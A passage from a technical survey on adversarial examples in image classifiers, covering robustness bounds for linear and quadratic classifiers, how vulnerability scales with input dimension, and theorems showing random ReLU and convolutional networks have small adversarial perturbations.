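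The theory also shows why matching the training rule to the attack matters. In a simulation with 60 training examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold budget rose as they added features. Adversarial training therefore produced the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm at ever larger budgets, and their bound on the extra error under attack shrinks relative to that threshold. If the regression instead chooses the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm and then faces a max-norm attack, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features. The bound doesn't prove that the damage is that large, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier examples in which such models become more fragile as features are added.

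### When no accurate linear classifier is robust

Changing the training rule can't help if every accurate linear classifier is fragile. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave a condition for this that doesn't depend on training at all. They measured robustness as the average Euclidean distance from an input to the boundary. For two classes of equal size, every linear classifier that doesn't give all inputs the same label satisfies

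average distance ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 4MR

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, M is the largest norm any input can have, and R is the error rate. They call the distance between the means the distinguishability of the classes. The first term is the maximum that Tanay and Griffin later found for the average distance when misclassified images count as negative. The second term is there because Fawzi and colleagues count every distance as positive. If the class means lie close together, a linear classifier can be accurate or robust but not both.

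They illustrated this with images that contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Each vertical-line image is also brighter by a small amount a at every pixel, and each horizontal-line image is darker by a. A person would use the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can't, because the two classes have the same average image once the brightness difference is removed. It can still classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. An image with d pixels is then a√d from the boundary, and no other linear classifier without errors keeps every image farther away than that. With 2×2 images and a = 0.05, that distance is 0.1, while the line is brighter than its background by 1.

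A quadratic classifier can distinguish the images by the direction of the line. If the pixels of a 2×2 image, from top to bottom, are x₁, x₂ in the left column and x₃, x₄ in the right, the score x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ equals (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), the product of the two diagonal differences. It is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, and the brightness offset a cancels out. The smallest successful attack removes one of the diagonal differences by changing two pixels by 0.5 each, a Euclidean distance of about 0.71, which visibly damages the line.

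For quadratic classifiers with score x·Ax, Fawzi and colleagues proved the bound

average distance ≤ 2√(K(D + 2MR))

Here D measures how much the classes differ in their average products of pairs of pixels, instead of in their average pixels. It is the sum of the singular values of half the difference between the two matrices of average products. K limits how unequal the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A may be. Classes with nearly equal means can differ a great deal in these products, so the bound allows for a robust quadratic classifier where no robust linear one exists. Fawzi and colleagues concluded from this that adversarial examples arise when a classifier isn't flexible enough for its task.

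Their experiments support this conclusion for digits but not for photographs. They trained support vector machines on images scaled to a Euclidean norm of 1. For 4s against 5s, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08 for a linear machine, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.32 for the most flexible one, which also made the fewest errors. For airplanes against automobiles from CIFAR-10, it was 0.04 for the linear machine and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the others. Every machine was fragile on the photographs, because these distances are small compared with 0.39, the average distance from a photograph to the nearest one of the other class.

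The bounds also don't explain the photograph results. The quadratic bound is at least 0.87, more than twice the distance to the nearest photograph of the other class, so it rules out nothing. The linear bound is also weak because, although the class means contribute only 0.06, the error term contributes 0.58 at a training error of 14.5%. The linear classifier is therefore far more fragile than the theorem requires, and some of that fragility may come from how it was trained.

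### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The weak-signal example did not establish when a changed answer counts as a mistake. *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) answers this for linear models by assuming that the correct label also follows a linear rule, with true weights w₀. A consistent attack flips the model's answer without changing the true score w₀·x. This condition is stricter than keeping the correct label the same, because it forbids even a small step toward the true boundary.

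The attacker can now use only perturbations perpendicular to w₀, so any part of the model's weights w that points along w₀ is out of reach. For a model with score w·x, a consistent attack exists exactly when

ε ≥ |w·x| / D

where D is the smallest dual norm that w can have after subtracting some multiple of w₀. It is the distance formula again, with the whole weight vector replaced by its misaligned part. For Euclidean attacks, D is the length of w times the sine of the angle between w and w₀, so a consistent attack has to travel 1/sin θ times the ordinary distance to the boundary. At 30 degrees it has to go twice as far, and at zero degrees no consistent attack exists. The angle plays the part of Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle, but measured from the true rule instead of from the nearest-centroid classifier.

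Whether the equal-weight classifier is vulnerable depends on what determines the true label, even when the weak inputs stay the same. If the label depends on the sum of the 10,000 weak numbers, the classifier is perfectly aligned and has no consistent adversarial examples. If the label instead depends on a separate strong input that the classifier ignores, its weights are entirely misaligned, and changing each weak number by at most about 0.02 is typically enough to produce an adversarial example.

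For Gaussian inputs with a typical norm of 1, the share of inputs that a Euclidean consistent attack can flip is

2Φ(ε√d × sin θ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an angle of 60 degrees and ε = 0.1, this is about 22% for 10 inputs and 99% for 1,000. The example keeps the norm of the whole input fixed, so each coordinate shrinks as d grows, and the attacker's budget becomes larger compared with the model's typical score.

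Vilucchio and colleagues then studied models with more parameters than training examples. In their setup, d hidden variables determine the true label, and the learner sees p noisy features derived from them. The attacker changes the hidden variables. The main theorems give each error rate as the solution of a small system of equations, in the limit where d, p and the number of training examples n grow in fixed proportion. Under consistent attack, the consistent boundary error counts only errors on inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, while the consistent robust error also counts inputs it had already misclassified.

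Over the range Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, raising p/n increased the consistent boundary error but lowered the consistent robust error. Both can happen because extra features improve ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model misclassifies 20% of clean inputs and another 10% only under attack, while a larger model misclassifies 10% of clean inputs and another 15% only under attack. The larger model is easier to fool on inputs it gets right, but its total error under attack is 25% rather than 30%. They suggest this could explain why experiments on large networks have disagreed about whether size helps or hurts robustness.

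They repeated the analysis with features computed from MNIST 0s and 1s and from Fashion-MNIST sandals and ankle boots. The consistent boundary error again rose with p/n, but whether the consistent robust error rose or fell depended on the amount of training data. The labels came from a linear classifier they had fitted to the features, so a "consistent" attack preserved that classifier's score but not necessarily what a person would see.

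A further test replaced the linear learner with a two-layer ReLU network, trained on synthetic data with 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 features. Under PGD attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.05, the boundary error rose and the consistent robust error fell as the number of features grew, as in the linear theory. The hidden layer always had 256 neurons, so the experiment did not test the effect of its width.

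## Whether vulnerability grows with input dimension

In the 2014 argument, larger images should be easier to attack because every input value adds a term to the attack's effect on the score. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score w·x is a sum over the same inputs. If the attack's effect and the score both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n, their ratio stays constant and extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. They stated that this requires the weights and pixel values to keep the same distribution as n grows.

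They tested the objection on 3s and 7s from MNIST, enlarging the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation and adding a little random noise to every pixel. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over the image, these perturbations would change each pixel by about 42 and 40 gray levels, respectively. They looked about equally strong, even though the larger images had 51 times as many inputs.

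### When the score keeps pace with the attack

Whether the ratio stays constant depends on how well the weights line up with the image. Suppose every weight has size m and every input value has size 1, so each term of w·x is either m or −m. If the signs of weight and input agree at 55% of the pixels, the score is 0.1mn, and an attacker can cancel it with ε = 0.1 for any n. Tanay and Griffin had this case in mind.

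If the signs agree only by chance, most terms cancel and the score is typically about m√n. The attack still moves the score by εmn, so an ε of 1/√n is enough. In this case, extra pixels help the attacker by reducing the ε needed, from 0.036 for a 784-pixel digit to 0.0026 for a 224×224 color photograph.

Training aligns the weights with the images, and enlarging a digit preserves this alignment because each new pixel provides the same evidence as its neighbors. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a more general result for digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. If every classifier of the small digits has adversarial examples at Euclidean distance ε with some probability, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them at distance bε with at least that probability, and the converse holds. Since the enlarged image has b² times as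 many pixels, the change per pixel is the same at both sizes.

A classifier for the enlarged images can average each block back to a single value and then apply the small-image classifier. Changing every pixel in a block by at most ε changes the block's average by at most ε, so this classifier is as robust as the original. Enlargement therefore doesn't make robust classification harder. If a network becomes more fragile on enlarged images, the cause lies in the network or its training.

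The same paper found CIFAR-10 classifiers far more vulnerable than digit classifiers with a similar number of inputs, so the number of inputs alone can't predict a classifier's vulnerability.

### Weights that shrink, but not fast enough

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defended a weaker version of the 2014 claim. They agreed that weights shrink as inputs are added, which the εmn formula ignores, but argued that in neural networks the weights shrink too slowly to cancel the effect of the added inputs.

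Their simplest case is one output neuron connected to all d input values. Designers usually draw a neuron's starting weights at random with a variance of 1/d, or a fixed multiple of it, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. A perturbation that changes each input by ε and matches the sign of every weight moves the output by

d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

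Without an attack, the output has a typical size of 1 if the inputs do, because random weights are uncorrelated with the image. With ε = 0.004, the attack moves the output by 0.11 when d = 784 and by 1.55 when d = 150,528. To keep the attack's effect constant, the weights would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d. Starting with smaller weights is impractical, because the signal would fade in a deep network and training would fail.

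### Why the architecture drops out

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this result to deep ReLU networks under the following assumptions:

- Each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and a path from input to output passes through each layer at most once.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of connections entering its neuron. This is He initialization, a common choice for ReLU networks.
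- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights at the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input value has equivalent paths to the output, meaning that the neurons along them have the same numbers of incoming connections.

Under these assumptions, the derivative of a class score with respect to one input value is typically of size 1/√d. The first-order damage therefore grows like √d for any p-norm, provided the budget allows the same change per pixel at every image size.

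In the proof, the derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is a sum over all active paths from that pixel to the score, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When this sum is squared, the products of two different paths average to zero over the random weights, because the paths separate somewhere and the weights there are uncorrelated. Each neuron on a path then contributes a factor of 1/k, where k is its number of incoming connections. This factor is the variance of the weight, 2/k, times the chance that the ReLU is on, ½.

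A random walk can go backward from the score, choosing one of the k incoming connections at random at every neuron. The probability that it follows a given path is the product of the same factors 1/k. The walk must end at some pixel, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. The pixels have equivalent paths, so the paths to each pixel have a total probability of 1/d, which is that pixel's mean squared derivative.

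Adding neurons doesn't change this. With 4 inputs and 3 hidden neurons, each pixel has 3 paths of probability 1/12. With 300 hidden neurons, it has 300 paths of probability 1/1,200. The total is 1/4 in both cases. The same cancellation occurs in convolutional networks, apart from small effects at the edges of the image.

Average pooling is an exception because it gives each of the k values it averages a fixed weight of 1/k, which is smaller than the usual 1/√k. In theory, a network that shrinks the image only by averaging could avoid the dependence on d entirely. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks per design, average pooling made networks more robust than max pooling or strided convolutions (filters that skip positions), with almost the same accuracy. But the benefit was smaller than predicted, and after training the gradients were about ten times as large as at the start. The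 theorem also doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the assumption about weights.

A more basic limit is that the theorem describes untrained networks. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the images, so experiments are needed to show whether the √d growth persists after training.

### Enlarged photographs

To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every size, and spread the filters' inputs further apart on larger images so that each filter covered the same part of the scene.

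The sum of absolute gradient values on test images grew in proportion to √d even after training, and the networks became more vulnerable. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't depend on their size. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a gray level, which is too small for an 8-bit file to record.

Training on PGD examples weakened the dependence of vulnerability on image size, and stronger training eventually removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the point where the dependence had nearly disappeared. For a given accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. So the vulnerability of convolutional networks doesn't necessarily grow with √d on large images.

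After about 50 passes through the data, the gradients shrank on the training images and no longer depended on image size, even without PGD training. On test images, they kept growing and scaled like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks revert to something like their initial behavior away from the points they trained on.

Part of this gap may reflect the networks' confidence rather than how steeply their class scores change. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes small whenever the network gives the correct class a probability near one, even if the scores still change steeply. Networks are usually more confident on training images, so their loss gradients there would be small at any image size. Comparing the gradients of the scores would separate the two effects. Confidence is less likely to explain the growth with √d on test images, where accuracy was the same at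 every size.

Copying pixels adds no information, so the group also tested photographs whose larger versions show more detail. They reduced about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes from 256 pixels to smaller sizes. Under ordinary training, vulnerability again grew with image size. With PGD training, however, the full-size photographs gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness than the reduced ones, so real detail can help a network that learns to use it robustly.

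### Why the SVM and the networks disagreed

Both experiments enlarged images without adding useful information, and both adjusted for image size when measuring perturbations. The most likely explanation for their opposite results is that the two kinds of model distribute their weights differently over the extra pixels.

A linear SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so if every pixel becomes k² identical copies, all the copies must receive the same weight. Dividing the original weight by k² leaves the scores unchanged, so the weights shrink in proportion to 1/d, which is fast enough to keep the attack's effect constant. The pixels in Tanay and Griffin's digits weren't exact copies, because of interpolation and noise, but the perturbation norm of 31 is close to the 33 that this reasoning predicts.

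When a photograph is enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, each pixel becomes 64 copies, and 63 of every 64 dimensions are unused. A neural network starts from random weights that differ between the copies. If its first layer connects every neuron to every pixel, gradient descent changes a neuron's weights for all copies of a pixel by the same amount, so the differences between those weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these differences by changing the copies by different amounts. Melamed and colleagues analyzed a similar case, in which the data lie on a flat sheet and the weights perpendicular to it keep their starting values.

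Melamed and colleagues tested this mechanism on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by larger factors made the network more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks off the sheet, but barely changed its robustness to attacks within the sheet. The argument is less exact for convolutional networks, which apply the same filter weights everywhere in the image. Still, the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged photographs used max pooling, so no layer was designed to average the copies.

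Another difference is batch normalization, which Galloway and colleagues called a confounding factor in the experiments on enlarged photographs. It keeps signals at a fixed scale during training and so helps preserve the conditions that the √d theorem assumes. When they replaced batch normalization with weight decay, the relationship between vulnerability and input dimension disappeared, and they concluded that the two have no inherent connection. Their result fits the SVM's, since weight decay also shrinks weights that contribute nothing to the scores. But it came from enlarged digits, on which weight decay had worked much better than on CIFAR-10, so it may not hold for photographs.

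### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

An image's ambient dimension is its number of input values. Its intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of ways the data vary near that image. Enlarging a photograph raises its ambient dimension but hardly affects its intrinsic dimension.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that a gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension makes two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable. In the proof, the data form clusters, each with a small random offset in directions that carry no other signal. For attacks that point off the data manifold, the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks as the gap grows and then levels off, while the max-norm perturbation shrinks toward zero. Both findings fit the √d result, because a fixed Euclidean distance spread evenly over d input values changes each one by only 1/√d of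 that distance.

The paper disagrees with Melamed and colleagues about the cause. With a logistic loss, the weights keep growing as training continues, in a direction determined by the training images, so their random starting values eventually become negligible. In this account, the network is vulnerable because it learns the offsets, which help to identify each cluster. This resembles boundary tilting along directions of low variance. In simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. But real training stops after a finite time, so both the starting weights and the learned offsets may contribute.

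The same paper tested the theory on photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. The number of input values rose from 12,288 at 64 pixels per side to 307,200 at 320, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. ResNet-18 networks reached 99% accuracy at all three, but max-norm PGD attacks fooled them more easily at higher resolutions. In another test, the researchers put a gray border around MNIST digits. Convolutional networks became more vulnerable as the border widened, although a classifier could have ignored it without losing accuracy.

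Intrinsic dimension is hard to measure, however. Three methods gave 13, 15 and 38 for MNIST and 28, 32 and 9 for CIFAR-10, so they disagree about which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension. The effect of intrinsic dimension on robustness is also unclear. Raising it in a simulation with 2,000 input values made networks more robust, but also moved the cluster centers further apart. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a result that points the other way, in which a ReLU network may need a size exponential in both the input and intrinsic dimensions to be robust on new data, even if a flat boundary can separate the classes.

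Unused dimensions also affect how to interpret the direction of an attack. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), the data lie on circles in spaces with 1, 10, 100 or 500 extra dimensions. Between 88% and 97% of FGSM perturbations point within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data. This result is informative with one extra dimension, where only 11% of random directions would be that close to perpendicular, but much less so with 500, where nearly all would be.

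### Photographs at four resolutions

The largest test so far is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues trained 192 networks on three datasets: vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), dishes in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated images labeled by which of ten generators made them (ResynthDB). They reduced large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. At each size they trained four kinds of model, each in four versions: one without a defense, one with JPEG compression, one with denoising and one with adversarial training.

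They attacked each network with PGD and measured distortion as the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per input value on a 0-to-1 scale. The table gives the MSE, in millionths, that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. A fall of 28× means that the attack needed one twenty-eighth as much MSE at the larger size as at the smaller one.

| Model | Food-30, 64 px | Food-30, 400 px | Fall | ResynthDB, 64 px | ResynthDB, 400 px | Fall |
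|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 12.5 | 0.449 | 28× | 7.50 | 0.0812 | 92× |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 7.8× | 6.93 | 0.0526 | 132× |
| EfficientNet | 11.5 | 0.845 | 14× | 6.36 | 0.758 | 8.4× |
| CLIP | 3.99 | 0.612 | 6.5× | 1.29 | 0.0494 | 26× |
| MobileNet, adversarially trained | 47.1 | 3.33 | 14× | 71.1 | 0.208 | 342× |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 316 | 56.8 | 5.6× | 51.5 | 0.219 | 235× |
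| EfficientNet, adversarially trained | 39.0 | 2.89 | 13× | 34.6 | 1.49 | 23× |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 6.58 | 1.33 | 4.9× | 25.5 | 0.976 | 26× |

Every network in the table was easier to fool at 400 pixels than at 64. On VegSeed, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network fell from 667 millionths at 64 pixels to 43 millionths at 400, though a different network was most robust at each size.

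These figures allow a rough comparison with the theories. The number of input values, d, grows 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. If the constant-ratio objection held, the required MSE wouldn't change. If vulnerability grew like √d, the required change per pixel would shrink like 1/√d and the MSE would fall 39-fold. If vulnerability grew in proportion to d, the MSE would fall about 1,500-fold. On Food-30, the required MSE fell by a factor of between 4.9 and 28 for all 16 combinations of model and defense, so vulnerability grew, but more slowly than √d.

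On ResynthDB, the vulnerability of some MobileNet and ResNet-50 models far exceeded the √d prediction, while that of EfficientNet and CLIP stayed below it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that input size may matter more when a task depends on weak cues. Image generators may leave faint traces that survive only at high resolution, and a classifier that adds up these traces would be vulnerable for the same reason as one that adds up many weak inputs.

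### What else changed with image size

CLIP received every image resized to 224×224, so its input dimension was constant. Yet as image resolution increased, the MSE needed to fool it fell by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30 and 26 on ResynthDB. A larger network input can't have caused this. A 64-pixel image does give the attacker fewer values to control, and enlarging it to 224 pixels turns the attacker's changes into smooth patterns. It also gives the network a blurrier picture to classify.

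The choice of MSE matters too, because it equals the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of input values. If an attack needs the same Euclidean distance at 256 and 400 pixels, its MSE falls by a factor of 2.4 just because the larger image has more values. For the undefended CLIP model, the MSE fell by factors of 1.8 on Food-30 and 2.6 on ResynthDB between these two sizes.

For some networks, the choice of measure even reverses the conclusion. The Euclidean distance needed to fool the undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 rose from about 0.41 at 64 pixels to 0.91 at 400, which implies greater robustness, but the MSE fell almost eightfold, which implies less. MSE is the more sensible choice if the visibility of a perturbation depends on the average change per pixel.

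Adversarial training also differed between sizes. The researchers stopped each training attack as soon as it fooled the network, so a network that was easier to fool trained on smaller perturbations and developed a weaker defense. This may help explain why adversarial training didn't remove the dependence on size here, although it had on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs. The three convolutional models had also all trained on ImageNet first, and their filters covered a smaller part of the scene at higher resolutions.

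Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle what causes the vulnerability. A different argument uses concentration-of-measure theorems to attribute it to the spread of the data, but the researchers found that image classes occupy too little of the input space for these theorems to give useful bounds.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effect of image size from those of architecture and training by using photographs enlarged by copying pixels, since an equally robust classifier is then known to exist at every size. One group of networks would begin with a fixed layer that averages the copies, which should make their vulnerability independent of size. The other networks would lack this layer and differ from one another in only one respect, such as the scale of their starting weights, batch normalization or weight decay. If one of these changes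 stopped vulnerability from growing with size, that would suggest the cause of the growth.

Each network should be tested against two attacks, one that can change every pixel separately and one that must change all copies of a pixel equally. The second attack has the same number of free variables at every input size. If vulnerability grew only under the first, the weakness would lie in the differences between copies, which never appear in the training images. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses a similar restriction, keeping the input size fixed and confining attacks to a smaller subspace. For a locally linear network, an attack confined to a random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions should do about half as much damage as an unrestricted attack of the same Euclidean size.

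Experiments on real photographs need one more comparison, because higher resolution adds detail as well as pixels. One could blur 400-pixel photographs to the level of detail of 64-pixel ones, then train networks on the blurred, sharp and small versions. Comparing the blurred and small versions would measure the effect of pixel count, and comparing the blurred and sharp versions would measure the effect of detail.

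## What has been proved for networks with random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from FGSM's success that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Several groups have since proved this for networks with random initial weights, under stated conditions. Their theorems involve no training data or correct labels, and in them an adversarial perturbation is a change much shorter than the input that flips the sign of the network's output.

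### Why a step of constant length is enough

The simplest case is a two-layer network with d inputs and k hidden neurons:

f(x) = (1/√k) × (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))

Here ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. The entries of each weight vector w are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, so the vector has length about 1. Each output weight a is +1 or −1 at random. The input x has length √d, so a typical entry has size 1.

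Each product w·x is then Gaussian with variance 1. The random signs make most of the k terms cancel, so their sum grows only like √k, which the factor 1/√k offsets. For a wide ReLU network, the output has a typical size of √½, or about 0.71, whatever d and k are.

The gradient is 1/√k times the sum of the vectors a·w over the neurons that are on. About half of the neurons are on, and their random signs again make the cross terms cancel on average, so the gradient's Euclidean norm is also about 0.71.

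If the gradient stays constant along the step, a step of length 2 against it changes the output by about 1.4, twice the output's typical size. This flips the sign in about 95% of random networks. The step length needed to flip the sign doesn't depend on d, but the input's length is √d. A step of length 2 is 7% of the length of a 784-pixel digit and 0.5% of the length of a 224×224 color photograph. This is the same √d advantage that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for gradients at initialization.

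The argument's one gap is that the gradient may change during the step. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its norm, a step meant to move the output by 2 moves it by 1.8 to 2.2. Proving a single-step theorem therefore requires showing that the gradient is nearly constant over a ball around x.

### The four theorems

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, for an attack that takes many small steps. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) reduced the attack to one step. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari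 and Wu, 2022) removed most of the limits on width and activation.

All four theorems cover fully connected networks and fix the input before drawing the weights. With high probability over the weights, the attack then flips the sign with a perturbation about √d times shorter than the input, apart from logarithmic or other slowly growing factors. They differ in these conditions:

| Theorem | Activation | Width | Layers | Attack |
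|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Each layer is a vanishing fraction of the one before | Any fixed number | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth | Less than exponential in d | Two | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | Between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24) | Two | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | The narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | Any fixed number | One gradient step |
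| Montanari and Wu | Almost any continuous function | Any, if every layer grows with d | Any fixed number | One gradient step |

### Many steps need only a steep response

The 2020 proof works even if the gradient changes direction along the attack's path. It shows that the gradient's norm stays above a constant throughout a ball of radius about √(log d) around the input. The attack recomputes the gradient continuously, so the output keeps falling at a rate no lower than that constant. The output starts at no more than about √(log d), so it reaches zero before the path leaves the ball.

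The gradient stays large because each layer is much narrower than the one before it. Even if many of a layer's inputs are off, the rest can still move its output in every direction. Within the ball, too few neurons switch off to prevent this.

In networks with random weights, nearby adversarial examples exist because the output changes quickly relative to its size as the input changes. This change doesn't have to be linear for the examples to exist, but linearity explains why a single step is enough to reach one.

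Daniely and Schacham also ran a small test on networks with 2 to 8 layers that they had trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled each image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, roughly the distance the theorem predicts for random weights.

### Keeping the gradient stable

For smooth activations, the proof bounds the curvature. In any one direction, each neuron contributes a curvature of order 1/d with a random sign, and after cancellations the total is also of order 1/d. But the bound must hold for every direction and every point in the ball at once, so the proof uses a finite grid with a number of points exponential in d. Ruling out a failure at any grid point raises the bound by a factor of √d, to about 1/√d.

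A step of length R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d. For a step of length 2 on a color photograph, the change is at most about 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the gradient's norm is about 0.71. The network can still be very nonlinear over distances comparable to √d, the length of the input.

The grid argument also has to cover the points between grid points. This is easy with a smooth activation, because neighboring points have nearly the same gradient. But the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. If a neuron switches on or off between two points, their gradients can differ no matter how close the points are, so a finer grid does not solve the problem.

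Bubeck and colleagues dealt with the kinks by counting the neurons that switch on or off. A step of length R changes a neuron's input by about R/√d, while that input typically has size 1, so few neurons switch. Between a grid point and the points around it, at most 4d neurons can switch. Together, these neurons change the gradient by at most about √(d/k), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is negligible if k is much larger than d. This is why their ReLU theorem requires more than d·log²d neurons. It excludes networks with about as many neurons as inputs, which the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers.

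Their simulations suggest that the effect begins at much smaller sizes than the proofs require. In networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the sign in all 10,000 trials once d and k both exceeded 50. The step size needed stayed roughly constant as either number grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k. The group described its theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

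### More layers and other activations

In a deeper network, a neuron that switches in one layer changes the inputs of every later layer. Bartlett and colleagues therefore wrote the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the neurons that switch in that layer, multiplied by the effect of the layers before and after it. The size of the grid depends on the narrowest layer up to that point, because later layers receive only what has passed through it.

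Their bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it becomes weak for deep networks. They also proved that, with probability at least 0.9, a random ReLU network with d inputs and at least d³ suitably wide layers gives outputs of the same sign for all inputs of a given length. This happens because each layer brings the representations of different inputs closer together. Two perpendicular inputs, for example, are only about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer. A network whose output never changes sign has no adversarial examples, so some limit on depth is unavoidable. Networks this deep are far from practical, since d³ is about 480 million for an MNIST digit.

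Montanari and Wu instead proved that the response is nearly linear along the gradient direction, without requiring near-linearity in the rest of the ball. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. But at a given input x, the hidden neurons depend on the first layer's weights only through the products w·x. The parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are independent of these products, so one can calculate the effect of a gradient step as if those parts had just been drawn.

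This method needs no grid, so it needs no upper limit on width. The earlier limits left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are robust, and the new theorem rules that out. The theorem allows activations with kinks, but for the most general ones it gives no rate at which the probability of success approaches one.

The scale of the input still matters. If the activation is zero until its input exceeds 1, and the norm of x is much smaller than √d, then every hidden neuron outputs zero and a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

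### Convolutional networks and a proof without linearity

A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its weights are less independent than the earlier proofs assume. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks with random weights, and the proof does not use linearity.

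The argument is simplest for an odd activation, where ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), so negating the input negates the output. Half of all rotations of the input therefore give a non-negative output and half give a non-positive one, where each rotation acts in the same way on the list of channel values at every position. In high dimensions, any set containing half of the rotations lies close to nearly all the others, by an isoperimetric inequality. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights, which leaves their distribution unchanged. The original input is therefore no more likely to be far from the boundary than a randomly rotated one.

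Only the first layer has to be random. There can be any number of later layers, of any width, and their response can be far from linear, as long as their activations are odd and their weights are independent of the first layer. For ReLU networks, Daniely proved a similar result with random weights in every layer.

This result weakens the claim that linearity is what makes random networks vulnerable, because symmetry and high dimension are enough for adversarial examples to exist. But the proof gives no way to find them. Montanari and Wu had made the same point about earlier isoperimetric arguments, which explain why adversarial examples are common but not why one gradient step finds them.

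Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, returned to a single gradient step. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation, one step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is the input's length divided by the square root of the number of input values, up to a constant. They note that this is essentially the smallest length possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a step of that order. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, but they conjecture that it holds there too.

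Both convolutional results assume more channels than photographs have. In the 2025 theorems, the guaranteed distance depends on d, the number of channels at each position, which is 3 for a color photograph. The 2026 theorem requires the number of input channels to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions.

### Networks that stay near their starting weights

These theorems matter more if they also hold after training, and Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that they do when training barely moves the weights. In this kind of training, called lazy training, the network has so many neurons that it can fit the data while each neuron's weights stay close to their initial values. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons, where each neuron's weight vector moves by at most C/√m for a constant C.

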